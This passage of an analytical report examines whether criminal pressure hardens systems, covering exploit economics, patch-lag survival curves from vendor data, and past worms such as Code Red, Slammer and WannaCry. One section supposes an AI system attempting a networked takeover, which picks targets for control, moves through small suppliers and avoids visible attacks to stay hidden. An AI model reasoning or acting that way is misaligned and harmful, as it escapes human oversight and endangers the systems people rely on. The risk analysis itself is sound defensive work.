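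Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explain this with a model in which an exploit is expensive to build and cheap to keep using. If a share θ of N machines has the flaw, and owners patch at a rate λ, then the number of machines still open to the exploit after time *t* is

Nθe^(−λt).

The attacker could build a second exploit at any point, but it makes sense to wait until the first one no longer earns enough. The best time to switch is

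T* = (1/δ) · ln[ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) · Δθ · N ].

Here C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue per machine, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. Δθ · N is the number of machines the new exploit could reach that the old one could not. The attacker waits longer if the new exploit is expensive, and switches sooner if it brings in more per machine or reaches many new machines. A second exploit for the same version of the same program reaches no new machines, so the attacker has little reason to build one.

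Allodi and colleagues tested the model on about two million records of attacks on customers of the security company Symantec. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. The clearest exception to the rule of one exploit per version was Internet Explorer 7, where criminals heavily attacked two flaws. This exception fits the theory because the exploit for one flaw was mostly a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so the second took almost no work to build.

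The data are from 2013 or earlier and cover one company's customers. Allodi and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that only a few people have the skill to write exploits. CrowdSec's figures on attacks within a day of publication show that criminals can now exploit a new flaw very quickly when they want to. But according to Cyentia, 38% of exploitation attempts still target flaws published more than ten years ago.

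Allodi and colleagues suggest that the owner of a system that is hard to update may do well to filter out the one attack that criminals are using. This is sensible against criminals, but it leaves the program's other flaws in place. Their model also allows for an attacker whose new exploits cost almost nothing. That attacker has no reason to wait and can use any flaw at any time, even one that gives access to few machines. Cheaper AI labour brings real attackers closer to this case.

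### Organisations that count on being overlooked

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that rely on old software, employ too few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. They cite UK government figures from 2025 on how common such habits are:

- 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.
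- 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password.
- 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

A business without a policy may still have laptops that update automatically, so probably more than 32% patch promptly. The other two figures are harder to discount.

Murphy and Stone think many of these organisations are making a fairly reasonable bet. A small firm that doesn't expect an attack has little reason to spend money on defence, and if a year passes without one, it has no reason to spend more the next. Manheim's phrase "secure by apathy" fits these firms, which stay weak because nobody attacks them.

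Companies tend to spend much more on security after a break-in, but Murphy and Stone point out that skilled staff are already scarce and rebuilding old systems can take years.

### Scarce skill, fear of arrest and restraint

The formula from Carlini and colleagues treats time and money as interchangeable. They admit this is a simplification, and a gang can't always find skilled people to hire. Before AI, according to Murphy and Stone, people had to make decisions at many stages of an attack, and vulnerable companies far outnumbered trained attackers. Someone with the right skills could usually earn a comfortable living legally. In one study they cite, turning a vulnerability into a working exploit took about three weeks on average.

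Fear of arrest also stops some attacks that would otherwise be profitable. Investigators often identify attackers by their habits, such as reusing tools or working at certain hours. Living abroad doesn't always protect a suspect. Murphy and Stone cite an alleged Chinese cybercriminal whom the US had arrested during a trip to Italy. They expect AI to weaken this deterrent, because an AI system can write new tools for each attack and work at any hour.

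Governments that tolerate hackers at home still press them to avoid attacks that would cause trouble with other countries. In 2021 a criminal group attacked Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, and set off panic buying of petrol across the American South. Murphy and Stone cite reports that the Russian government was unhappy with the group.

The Center for AI Safety gives restraint a much larger role. It says power, water and other infrastructure seems to avoid routine failures more because potential attackers hold back than because the systems are secure. It calls this a "cyberattack overhang". Its best evidence is Volt Typhoon, an extensive Chinese effort to get inside US infrastructure networks, including ports and energy and water controls, so as to be able to disrupt them later. If a government prepares a disruptive attack and then holds back, the lack of disruption doesn't show that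 the systems are secure.

Murphy and Stone doubt that restraint explains why most organisations escape attack, because attackers can't reliably predict how much damage they will do. The Colonial Pipeline group, for example, said afterwards that it hadn't meant to cause fuel shortages. Restraint also becomes harder to maintain as the number of attackers grows.

People disagree about this partly because they are thinking of different targets. A government may hold back from attacking a power grid because it fears retaliation, while a dental practice isn't worth its time. Both systems can go unattacked even if nobody has fixed their weaknesses.

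How AI could change things depends on which explanation is right. If attacks are rare because they are unprofitable, lowering their cost will make more of them worthwhile. If capable people are holding back, the danger comes from new people who won't. Schneier on Security argues that long professional training tends to instil ethical norms along with skill, and that people who get the ability from a tool may never absorb those norms. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The essay regards this claim as partly real and partly bravado, but people who could do serious damage were at least willing to warn the government.

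### Criminals can already buy cheap tools

Cheaper labour may well change much less than the formula implies, because most criminals buy or rent exploits rather than employ skilled people to write them. In *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, Allodi (2018) describes infiltrating a prominent Russian market where criminals trade attack technology, and Allodi and colleagues report that mass attackers seldom build their own. One skilled writer can serve many customers, so each customer already pays only a small part of the cost of an exploit.

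If turning access into money is the hardest part, as Herley argues, easier break-ins might only give criminals more access that they can't sell.

Recent figures are consistent with criminals leaving most weak systems alone. VulnCheck's researchers found public exploits for about 10,500 flaws in 2025, CIO Dive reports. The number of exploits had risen 16.5% in a year, largely because of AI-generated code, much of which didn't work. Attackers used less than 1% of vulnerabilities that year. In the first half of 2026, according to Garrity, the number of published flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, but the number of newly exploited flaws rose only 10%. Of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws.

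Mosk found a similar pattern at the large US companies that received Claude Mythos Preview. The number of vulnerabilities they disclosed more than doubled relative to Chinese technology firms without access. Attackers had previously exploited 1.4% of the US companies' flaws within a month of disclosure, and that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. A separate comparison with large non-Chinese firms showed no change in the number of flaws exploited. If a shortage of known flaws had been the main thing holding criminals back, the extra disclosures should have led to more attacks.

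These results cover just the first months after the new models arrived, when Anthropic was giving its strongest hacking model only to selected defenders. Garrity also warns that evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a flaw is published, so the count for early 2026 will grow.

The argument is also much stronger for popular products than for rarely used ones. Someone who sells exploits needs buyers, and the buyers need victims, so hardly anyone will offer an exploit for a program that 3,000 clinics use. Even catalogued flaws often have no ready-made exploit code. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study of 75,807 flaws in which only 3,164, about 4%, had public exploit code. An attacker who can produce exploits with little effort doesn't depend on what is for sale, and gains the most against programs for which no one sells exploits. The figures above might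 not include such attacks, because software written for a single company rarely has entries in the public catalogue.

### Attackers who do not want money

Many attackers have never cared about profit. Carlini and colleagues mention the Morris worm, an early internet worm that they attribute mainly to curiosity, and the hackers who defaced the US Department of Justice's website in 1996 for ideological reasons. Governments break into systems to steal secrets or disable an opponent's infrastructure. Herley points out that for many such attackers, getting in is the whole aim, so the difficulty of turning access into money doesn't protect the victim.

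An attack can also cause far more damage than it earns the attacker. The WannaCry worm, which investigators attributed to North Korea, caused more than $4 billion in losses and collected about $250,000 in ransom, according to Murphy and Stone, or roughly $16,000 of damage for every dollar of income. A criminal interested only in the income might have decided that the attack wasn't worth the trouble, but someone who wanted to cause damage would still have had a reason to launch it.

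Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, shows how a neglected system can fail when a determined attacker targets it. In March 2017 its staff patched a critical flaw within days of the announcement but missed one old web application. An audit years earlier had recommended keeping an accurate inventory of the company's systems, which might have revealed the gap. Murphy and Stone suggest that less motivated attackers might not have noticed the application before it was replaced in routine maintenance. Chinese state hackers began their attack in May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. Criminals would have wanted those records too, so obscurity alone can't have protected the company, but until May its history gave outsiders little reason to suspect how poor its security was.

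An AI system attempting a networked takeover would also have aims other than profit. It might steal money to pay for computing power, but it wouldn't need to profit from each machine. It might use a router that a thief could sell for 18 cents as one of many machines under its control, or go through a small supplier with nothing worth stealing to reach a larger company.

An AI attacker would still need time and computing power to find flaws and run attacks. Herley also notes that attacks on millions of machines are very visible and so alert defenders, which would be a serious problem for an attacker that needed to stay hidden. An AI attacker would therefore probably leave many weak systems alone too. But it would choose its targets by how much control they offered, and criminals have had little reason to test systems on that basis.

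## How long systems stay unpatched

Software makers usually write patches promptly. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, estimate that a patch is ready for 78% of vulnerabilities before they become public. Their fitted curve implies that makers release half of the remaining patches within about ten days. System owners take much longer to install patches. If owners take long enough, premise 4 of the hardening claim (that repairs cover most systems) fails even for the few flaws that criminals use.

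### How researchers measure patch lag

Each way of measuring patch lag leaves out different systems. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, scans the whole internet for machines that still have a given flaw. Its scans cover organisations whether or not they are customers, but only their internet-facing machines, and only flaws that Bitsight can detect without breaking in. Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanning, collects records from its customers' own machines. These include laptops and internal servers, but only at organisations that pay for the service. Surveys reach small firms that neither company covers well, but they often record intentions, such as a policy of updating within two weeks, instead of when machines were actually updated.

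Researchers also measure patch lag from different starting points. Strictly, it begins when the maker releases the patch. Qualys counts either from the day its tools first find the flaw on a customer's machine or from the day CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Bitsight counts from when its scans first find the flaw at an organisation, which may be years after the patch came out.

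### Reading a survival curve

An average repair time includes only completed repairs. If an owner takes ten days to patch each of nine machines and never patches a tenth, the average is ten days. It would still be ten days if another fifty machines were unpatched.

A survival curve accounts for the machines that are still unpatched. The method comes from medicine, where researchers follow patients after a diagnosis. For patches, the curve S(t) is the share of systems still vulnerable after *t* days. The median patch lag is the number of days the curve takes to fall to 50%. If the curve flattens well above zero, hardly anyone is patching the remaining systems.

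Lohn and Jackson use the simplest possible curve,

S(t) = e^(−t/144),

which means that each day owners patch one in 144 of the systems that are still vulnerable. Half are still vulnerable after about 100 days, 8% after a year and 0.6% after two years. Lohn and Jackson based the rate on a study in which about half of all vulnerabilities had half of their patches in place within about 100 days.

Using a single patching rate means assuming that an owner who has ignored a patch for a year is as likely to install it tomorrow as one who heard about it this morning. This is implausible, and Lohn and Jackson themselves point out that some systems update at once while others may never be able to.

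Now take an invented population in which 80% of systems have a half-life of 14 days and the other 20% have a half-life of 700 days. The first group might be laptops that update themselves, and the second might be servers that nobody wants to restart. The curve is

S(t) = 0.8 × 2^(−t/14) + 0.2 × 2^(−t/700).

The median patch lag in this model is about 20 days, a fifth of the first model's. Yet 14% of systems are still vulnerable after a year and about 10% after two years. In the first model, 8% are still vulnerable after a year. The mean patch lag in this model is about 218 days, eleven times the median.

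The table compares both models with measurements from Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), which covers flaws in CISA's catalogue and counts time from the day CISA listed each one.

| Days | One rate for all systems | Mixed population | Qualys, year to October 2024 | Qualys, year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 76% | 60% | 68% |
| 28 | 82% | 39% | 27% | 35% |
| 91 | 53% | 19% | 15% | 21% |
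| 182 | 28% | 17% | 9% | 13% |
| 364 | 8% | 14% | 5% | 9% |

The measured curves look much more like the mixed population of fast and slow owners. In the year to October 2024, the share still unpatched fell between day 7 and day 28 at a rate that would halve it every 18 days. Between day 280 and day 364, halving it would have taken about 260 days. This can happen without any owner slowing down, because the fast owners finish patching and after a few months mostly slow ones are left.

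A median therefore gives very little information about the long tail. If the slow group in the invented population never patched, the median would still be about 20 days, but a fifth of the systems would stay vulnerable permanently.

### What the 2026 reports found

In the latest edition of Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, 31% of data breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. This was the first time in the report's 19 years that more breaches began this way than with stolen passwords, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026).

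Qualys supplied some of the patching data for that report and also published its own longer analysis, which covers 1.01 billion records from more than 10,000 organisations between November 2021 and October 2025. Each record is one catalogued flaw on one machine. In the latest year, the median time from CISA's listing to repair was 13 days and the mean was 36.5 days. Both figures leave out the records that were still open. The survival curve, which includes them, puts the median at around 17 days.

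Between the last two years of data, the mean time from detection to repair fell from 32 days to 23.6, but the share of records still open after 364 days rose from 5.1% to 9.0%. The mean includes only completed repairs, so it may have fallen partly because some slow repairs weren't finished yet.

The 9% represents 47.3 million records, almost exactly the 47.1 million that were still open when the data end. Flaws that CISA listed late in the period had not been in the catalogue for a full year by then, so some of these machines may be late to be patched rather than abandoned. Qualys thinks the short observation time makes the tail look slightly better than it is, but the close match between the two numbers suggests that it makes the tail look worse. The 5.1% from the previous year is the safer figure, because those flaws had longer to be fixed. Either way, a year after an official warning,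 a noticeable share of machines belonging to organisations that pay for vulnerability scanning still had a flaw that attackers were known to use.

In Verizon's report, which covers more than 13,000 organisations, only 26% of the catalogued flaws were fully fixed in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

Verizon's 26% is probably lower than the 91% of records that Qualys counts as closed because Verizon's figure covers only flaws that were fully fixed. Qualys counts each machine separately, whereas an organisation has fully fixed a flaw only when it has patched every affected machine. If an organisation has 14 affected machines and each has an independent 91% chance of being patched, the chance that all 14 are patched is about 27%. Verizon's figure is more relevant to an attacker who needs just one way into the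 organisation.

Both reports attribute slow patching to the amount of work. The number of catalogued flaws that organisations had to patch rose by nearly 50% in 2025, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). The number of flaws in Qualys's records rose by 78% in the latest year and nearly eightfold over four years. Some of that growth may come from customers scanning more of their machines, so a typical network doesn't necessarily have eight times as many flaws as before.

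There may also be a limit to how fast people can patch. In each of the four years, 58% to 64% of Qualys's records were still open a week after detection. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) quotes Verizon's suggestion that this could be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching. If so, the limit applies only where people have to test, approve and schedule each patch, not to software that updates itself, such as Chrome.

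### The slowest systems are often the central ones

Qualys also looked at 52 flaws for which it had complete dates. The median repair time was consistently under 14 days on laptops and other user devices, but often several months on servers and network equipment.

| Flaw | Where it is found | Median days to repair | Mean days to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpoolFool | Windows printing service | 13 | 62 |
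| Spring4Shell | Toolkit that programmers build into business software | 49 | 266 |
| Veeam credentials flaw | Backup systems | 116 | 196 |
| WebLogic flaw | Servers that run business applications | 125 | 242 |
| Cisco IOS XE flaw | Network equipment | 232 | 263 |

Qualys chose these flaws because it had good information about the attacks on them, so they are probably better known than average. One would expect owners to patch well-known flaws faster, so the long delays are more striking.

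Owners have understandable reasons to patch these systems slowly. Restarting the equipment that connects a hospital's buildings, for example, interrupts everyone's work, so the patch has to wait for a night when the interruption is acceptable and someone is available to undo the patch if it goes wrong.

Tenable, which also contributed data to Verizon's report, found that in nearly every product category more than half of the affected machines still had the catalogued flaw. The worst category was tools for software developers, followed by virtualisation software (which runs many virtual computers on one physical machine) and then tools that technicians use to manage other people's computers remotely.

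These categories matter out of proportion to their numbers, because each of these products gives access to many other systems. Ransomware groups already attack virtualisation software for this reason. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes how they can make every virtual computer on it unusable at once by encrypting its storage. Many of the targets that would give an attacker the most control are also the slowest to receive patches.

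### How quickly attackers move

Patch lag does more harm the sooner attackers use a new flaw. Google's researchers have tracked the average time to exploit for flaws that attackers did use. It was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *Google Mandiant* (Breaker Rolfe, 2024) reports that it fell from 32 days to five in 2023.

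A few very early attacks can produce an average of −7 days even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers first use nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the average is −7 days. Real data include such early attacks. Among Qualys's 52 flaws, attackers used one in Windows 182 days before its disclosure and one in WinRAR, a file-compression program, 110 days before.

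Early attacks are still common. Attackers used half of those 52 flaws before disclosure and three more on the day of disclosure. But the total number of unknown flaws in use has not risen sharply. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) at Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The averages rest on fairly small samples (112 flaws for 2024, according to Qualys) and leave out flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. Mandiant, the Google company that publishes the figures, does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches.

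Qualys reports that for 88% of the 52 flaws it studied, organisations patched more slowly than attackers exploited. This comparison is hard on defenders because it measures the average time to patch against the first known attack on anyone. If a spy agency attacks one ministry in March, a company that patches in April hasn't necessarily been harmed. In more than half of the cases, the attack also came on or before the day of disclosure, so defenders couldn't have patched first.

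The other cases are better evidence of how quickly owners patch. Attackers first used the WebLogic flaw 71 days after its disclosure, and the average repair took 242 days. Even when spies or criminals exploit a flaw before the patch is released, most potential victims still have time to protect themselves. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, a document-sharing system, before the patch arrived in July 2025, and three more groups did so afterwards. Slow patching mattered a great deal for the later groups' victims.

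Installing a patch also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that attackers place on network equipment and similar devices. In the cases Mandiant investigated, the intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days. Such a device could count as patched in surveys while an intruder still controlled it.

### Do owners patch attacked flaws faster?

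If criminal pressure forces repairs, owners should be quicker to fix the flaws that criminals use than the flaws that criminals ignore. Qualys's analysis can't test this because it includes only flaws that attackers have used. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) has the best comparison among these sources. It uses Bitsight's scans of more than a million organisations to track about a fifth of the flaws in CISA's catalogue and other flaws that Bitsight could detect.

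Among flaws catalogued as exploited by attackers, half of the detected cases were gone after 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Attacked flaws therefore disappear about 3.5 times faster, which supports the claim that constant hacking hardens the internet.

Some of that difference has nothing to do with attacks. Nearly 60% of the catalogued flaws had the highest severity rating, "critical", compared with about 30% of the others, and owners tend to fix severe flaws first in any case. Comparing flaws of the same severity shrinks the gap:

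- Owners fixed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast if they were in the catalogue.
- For flaws rated "high", one level down, the factor was 1.8.
- For medium-severity flaws there was almost no difference.

The medium-severity result weakens the hardening claim. Attackers were using these flaws and the US government had said so publicly, but owners took about as long to fix them as to fix flaws that nobody was known to be using. Many organisations seem to decide what to patch based more on severity ratings than on what criminals are doing.

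The catalogue also sets deadlines, so organisations may be repairing flaws faster because of the government rather than criminals. CISA's deadlines bind only US federal agencies, so comparing agencies with other organisations gives a rough way to separate the two effects. On average, federal agencies fixed 63% more of the catalogued flaws on time than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations fixed 34.2%. Some of this gap may come from size, since federal agencies are mostly large and Edwards found that larger organisations repair faster. The original directive required agencies to report their progress but didn't penalise missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

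CISA's own figures, from around the time the catalogue passed 1,000 entries, show a similar pattern. The share of catalogued flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% at state and local governments and infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scanning service. The second group was probably more careful than average, since it had volunteered for scanning, and it faced the same criminals. But without the federal deadlines, it improved less than half as much.

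CISA found that organisations repaired catalogued flaws faster than other flaws, but by a much smaller margin than Bitsight found. The average repair was nine days faster, or 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. The two results don't contradict each other, because CISA gives means for organisations it works with and Bitsight gives medians for organisations worldwide. They show that the estimated effect of an attack on patching depends heavily on whose machines are measured.

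Ransomware gives the clearest sign that criminals themselves speed up repairs. Among catalogued flaws with the same deadline, owners made repairs about 2.5 times as fast when ransomware gangs were known to use the flaw. CISA started publishing its ransomware labels only in October 2023, so for most of that year owners can't have been reacting to the labels. More likely, they had seen what ransomware did to other companies. The severity of the flaws may also explain part of the difference, but the result fits Microsoft's response to the conspicuous worms of the early 2000s.

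Many systems don't get even these repairs. About 35% of the organisations had at least one catalogued flaw visible from the internet at some point in 2023, and among organisations with 50,000 employees or more it was 85%. Overall, owners fixed 40% of cases by CISA's deadline. In June 2026 CISA issued a new directive that shortens the deadline for the most urgent repairs to three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*. In some situations, agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch (CISA, 2026).

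Routine maintenance accounts for some of the patching that people might credit to criminal pressure. Qualys found that owners had fixed 12% of the latest year's records before CISA listed the flaw. It attributes this to organisations that predict which flaws attackers will use, but ordinary monthly updates would have had the same effect. Edwards found that flaws with a six-month deadline were an exception to the general pattern that shorter deadlines bring quicker repairs. Most of these flaws were about two and a half years old when CISA listed them, so any regular update would have fixed them.

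The comparison casts doubt on premise 5, that an AI attacker would need the same weaknesses criminals use. Even if criminal pressure caused the whole difference between 174 and 621 days, it sped up repairs only for the flaws criminals use. Half of the detected cases of other flaws were still there 20 months later, open to any attacker who could write new exploits with little effort.

### Devices without patches and code inside other code

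No one writes patches for end-of-life devices, so the number of vulnerable ones falls only when owners replace or unplug them. Suppose 60,000 routers of a hypothetical model, the Larkfield 2, are still in use when a researcher publishes the second flaw in 2025, and owners throw away half of the remaining routers every four years. About 50,000 vulnerable routers would still be running a year later, and 30,000 after four years. This can happen even if no one ignores a warning, because people keep routers that still work.

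Old systems of this kind also exist outside homes, as the hijacked mail servers that HoneyLabs traced showed. Edwards found an unusual concentration at schools and universities of a 2012 flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, even though a patch had long been available. Edwards suspects that these institutions have many servers that somebody set up and forgot.

End-of-life devices are hard to count by scanning the internet. Researchers have to reach each device, identify its model and find out when the maker stopped supporting it. Many home devices sit behind a router that hides them from scans, although the router itself remains reachable.

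Shared code causes a different delay. Programmers rarely write everything themselves, and instead copy in libraries, which are ready-made code for common jobs such as encryption. Suppose the Larkfield 2 contains an encryption library maintained by volunteers, who fix a flaw in it in March. The router company has to notice the fix, build the new version into its own software, test it and publish an update, which takes until June. An owner who installs the update in August has been exposed for five months, two of them after the company released its update. If the company never rebuilds its software, the owner has nothing to install and probably doesn't know that the library exists.

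Spring4Shell, a flaw in a toolkit that programmers build into business software written in Java, is a real example of this kind. In Qualys's data, the median repair took 49 days but the mean was 266 days, the largest ratio of mean to median that Qualys highlights. One plausible explanation is that companies quickly updated the programs they knew about and then spent many months finding the others.

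Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, became famous in 2014. Bitsight was still finding it in 2023, years after anyone who was going to respond to the publicity had done so. Owners fixed only 0.44% of those cases by CISA's deadline.

### What the figures leave out

Most of these numbers come from companies that sell a solution to the problem they measure. Qualys, which sells automated repair, concludes that only automated repair can keep up. Tenable recommends "exposure management", which it sells. The counts may still be accurate, and Qualys did report that patching got faster for two years before it got slower. But the conflict of interest is a good reason to trust the companies' counts more than their conclusions.

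Some of the methods behind these data make systems look more exposed than they are. A scanner often identifies a flaw from the software's version number, but a firewall may block the attack or the vulnerable feature may be switched off. Qualys itself says that only a fraction of the flaws with high risk scores are exploitable in a given organisation after accounting for its other defences. Edwards also acknowledges that some owners may have protected old systems in other ways.

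Bitsight's repair times are probably too long for another reason. If it starts scanning for a flaw three years after the patch, it misses the owners who fixed it quickly and measures only the slow ones. It began looking for one Microsoft Exchange flaw from 2020 in September 2023, and in its data nobody fixed that flaw by the deadline. This could also distort the comparison with uncatalogued flaws, because Bitsight tends to start scanning for urgent flaws sooner and so catches more of their quick repairs. Edwards found that this timing affected the results on deadlines far less than severity, the deadline itself and ransomware did.

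Other gaps in the data make patching look better than it is. An organisation that pays Qualys to look for vulnerabilities probably cares more about them than one that doesn't, and its list of machines may still be incomplete. If everyone has forgotten a server, it can go both unrecorded and unpatched. Internet scans can find some of these servers, but not equipment inside a factory or clinic.

All of the studies also depend on someone having published the flaw. For software written for a single company, researchers usually have no publication date to count from.

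## What past worm outbreaks found unpatched

A worm infection proves that a machine was vulnerable, whereas a scan can make a system look more exposed than it is. Large outbreaks therefore give a rough test of how ready the internet was on the day they began.

### Six outbreaks in figures

Researchers could count the machines infected with Code Red, Slammer or Witty because those machines sent traffic to network telescopes. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy) gives a count for the Code Red outbreak of July 2001. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) covers Slammer, and *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) covers Witty, a smaller outbreak a year later.

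The best sources here on the 1988 Morris worm are GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), an inquiry by the US Congress's auditors, and Spafford's hour-by-hour chronology in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) describes what WannaCry did to the National Health Service (NHS) in England. NotPetya's size is much less certain because it spread mostly inside company networks, where network telescopes could not detect it.

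| Worm | Patch released | Outbreak | Machines infected | Time to reach most victims | Damage | What ended the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | During the outbreak | 2 November 1988 | 1,000 to 6,000 | Hours | $100,000 to $10 million | Fixes from university programmers; most sites were clear in two days |
| Code Red | June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 359,000 | 14 hours | $2.6 billion, including later strains | A stopping date in the program (it resumed on 1 August) |
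| Slammer | July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | At least 75,000 | 10 minutes | Cancelled flights, cash machine failures | It ran out of machines to infect |
| Witty | 18 March 2004 | 19 March 2004 | About 12,000 | 45 minutes | Destroyed data on infected machines | It ran out of machines to infect |
| WannaCry | March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | More than 200,000 | Cut short the same day | More than $4 billion | A researcher activated a kill switch |
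| NotPetya | March 2017 | 27 June 2017 | No reliable count | Unknown | About $10 billion | No single event |

Some of these numbers are little better than guesses. The often-quoted figure of 6,000 computers infected by the Morris worm began as an estimate that it had infected 10% of the machines at MIT. Somebody then applied that rate to the whole internet, which had about 60,000 computers. According to GAO, a Harvard researcher who asked users at other sites estimated the total at 1,000 to 3,000. The range of losses in the table comes from the same researcher, while Zalud (1989), in *Viruses*, reported $96 million. The NotPetya figure is a widely quoted White House estimate.

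Network telescopes count IP addresses, and many machines change address from day to day, so one machine can be counted several times. In the first half of August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw Code Red traffic from two million addresses, but never from more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. Their figure of 359,000 infected machines covers a single day, which limits the overcounting.

The counts also missed some infected machines. Mikko (2004), writing for the security company F-Secure in *Witty once more*, thought 12,000 was too low for Witty because many infected machines broke down almost at once or sat behind other firewalls. The figure of 200,000 for WannaCry is roughly the number of computers it locked. Hutchins, writing on MalwareTech, says it spread to between 3 and 16 million, and that the kill switch kept most of them from being locked.

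### Speed and the supply of weak machines

The growth of a worm roughly follows the logistic curve that epidemiologists use for diseases:

I(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))).

Here I(t) is the number of infected machines at time *t*, K is the number of vulnerable machines the worm can reach, r is the growth rate, and m is the time at which half of those machines are infected. At first I(t) doubles every ln 2 / r. Growth slows when most of the worm's attempts reach machines that are already infected or were never vulnerable, and the total levels off at K.

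*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of machines infected by Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes, while the number infected by Slammer doubled about every 8.5 seconds. If each worm had started from one machine and could reach 75,000 vulnerable ones, Code Red would have infected half of them after about ten hours and Slammer after about 2 minutes and 20 seconds, but both would have stopped at 75,000. Although Code Red spread much more slowly, it actually infected nearly five times as many machines as Slammer because more machines were vulnerable to it.

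Neither worm followed the curve to the end. Slammer slowed after about three minutes because its traffic began to clog networks, and Code Red reached its stopping date while it was still growing.

Slammer and Witty levelled off by themselves, so their infection totals are estimates of K, the number of reachable machines that were still unpatched. WannaCry's total is a minimum for K, because the kill switch cut the outbreak short.

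If owners had patched half of the 75,000 machines before Slammer arrived, the curve implies that the worm would have had half as many victims. It would also have grown more slowly, doubling about every 17 seconds, because its attempts would have succeeded half as often. But it would still have infected half of the unpatched machines in under five minutes, too fast for people to respond. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but Moore and colleagues found that the worm had already infected almost every machine it could, so the blocking eased the load on networks without limiting the spread.

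### Patches that were already out

In five of the six outbreaks, the software's maker had released a patch before the worm appeared. Owners had at least three weeks to install the patch before Code Red, about eight weeks before WannaCry, more than three months before NotPetya and about six months before Slammer. Owners still often take this long to patch, especially on servers and network equipment.

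Many of Code Red's victims probably didn't know they had anything to patch. The worm attacked web server software, which normally runs day and night, but the number of infected machines rose sharply around 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening. Moore and colleagues suspect that these were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server. Even Microsoft, which had written both the software and the patch, was infected. Its networks had the most infected machines, up to 200 at once.

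The NHS inquiry gives the most detailed account of how an organisation misses a patch. NHS Digital, which runs national computer systems, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April 2017 asking trusts, which run hospitals, to install Microsoft's patch. Nobody had a formal way to check whether they did. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 of the 236 trusts and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve. It issued 39 security alerts between March and May, so trusts had a lot of other work to do besides installing this patch.

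Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, and their owners could have installed the patch. About 5% of NHS computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft no longer issued patches. Trusts depended on suppliers to update the copies of Windows XP inside their MRI scanners, and the suppliers' support was often poor. The National Audit Office adds that better-managed firewalls would have protected trusts whether or not they had patched.

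The number of machines WannaCry infected is a poor guide to the harm it did. It infected 34 NHS trusts and 595 family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts reported no infection but were disrupted, for example because they shut down email as a precaution or shared systems with an infected trust. NHS England estimated that the attack led to about 19,000 cancelled appointments, and five trusts had to divert emergency patients to other hospitals.

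The infected trusts also tended to be large. Of the 34, 23 had more staff than the median trust. Inspectors' ratings of a trust's leadership showed no clear relationship with infection. Some trusts blamed mergers, which had left them with many different versions of Windows to maintain. A bigger organisation also has more machines, and so more chances to leave one unpatched.

### How much criminal pressure these systems had faced

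The Code Red worm infected 359,000 machines despite years of criminal probing, which suggests that constant attacks had not hardened many systems enough. Before the outbreak, between 100 and 600 sources probed Moore and colleagues' network telescope in every two-hour period, most likely looking for vulnerable machines.

This is weaker evidence against the hardening claim than it seems. The flaw that Code Red used had been public for only a month, so years of earlier probes could not have led anyone to fix it. There was also much less profit-seeking crime then, as Healey points out, and few people had heard of computer worms when the Morris worm appeared. The first four outbreaks therefore hit systems that had faced far less criminal pressure than today's.

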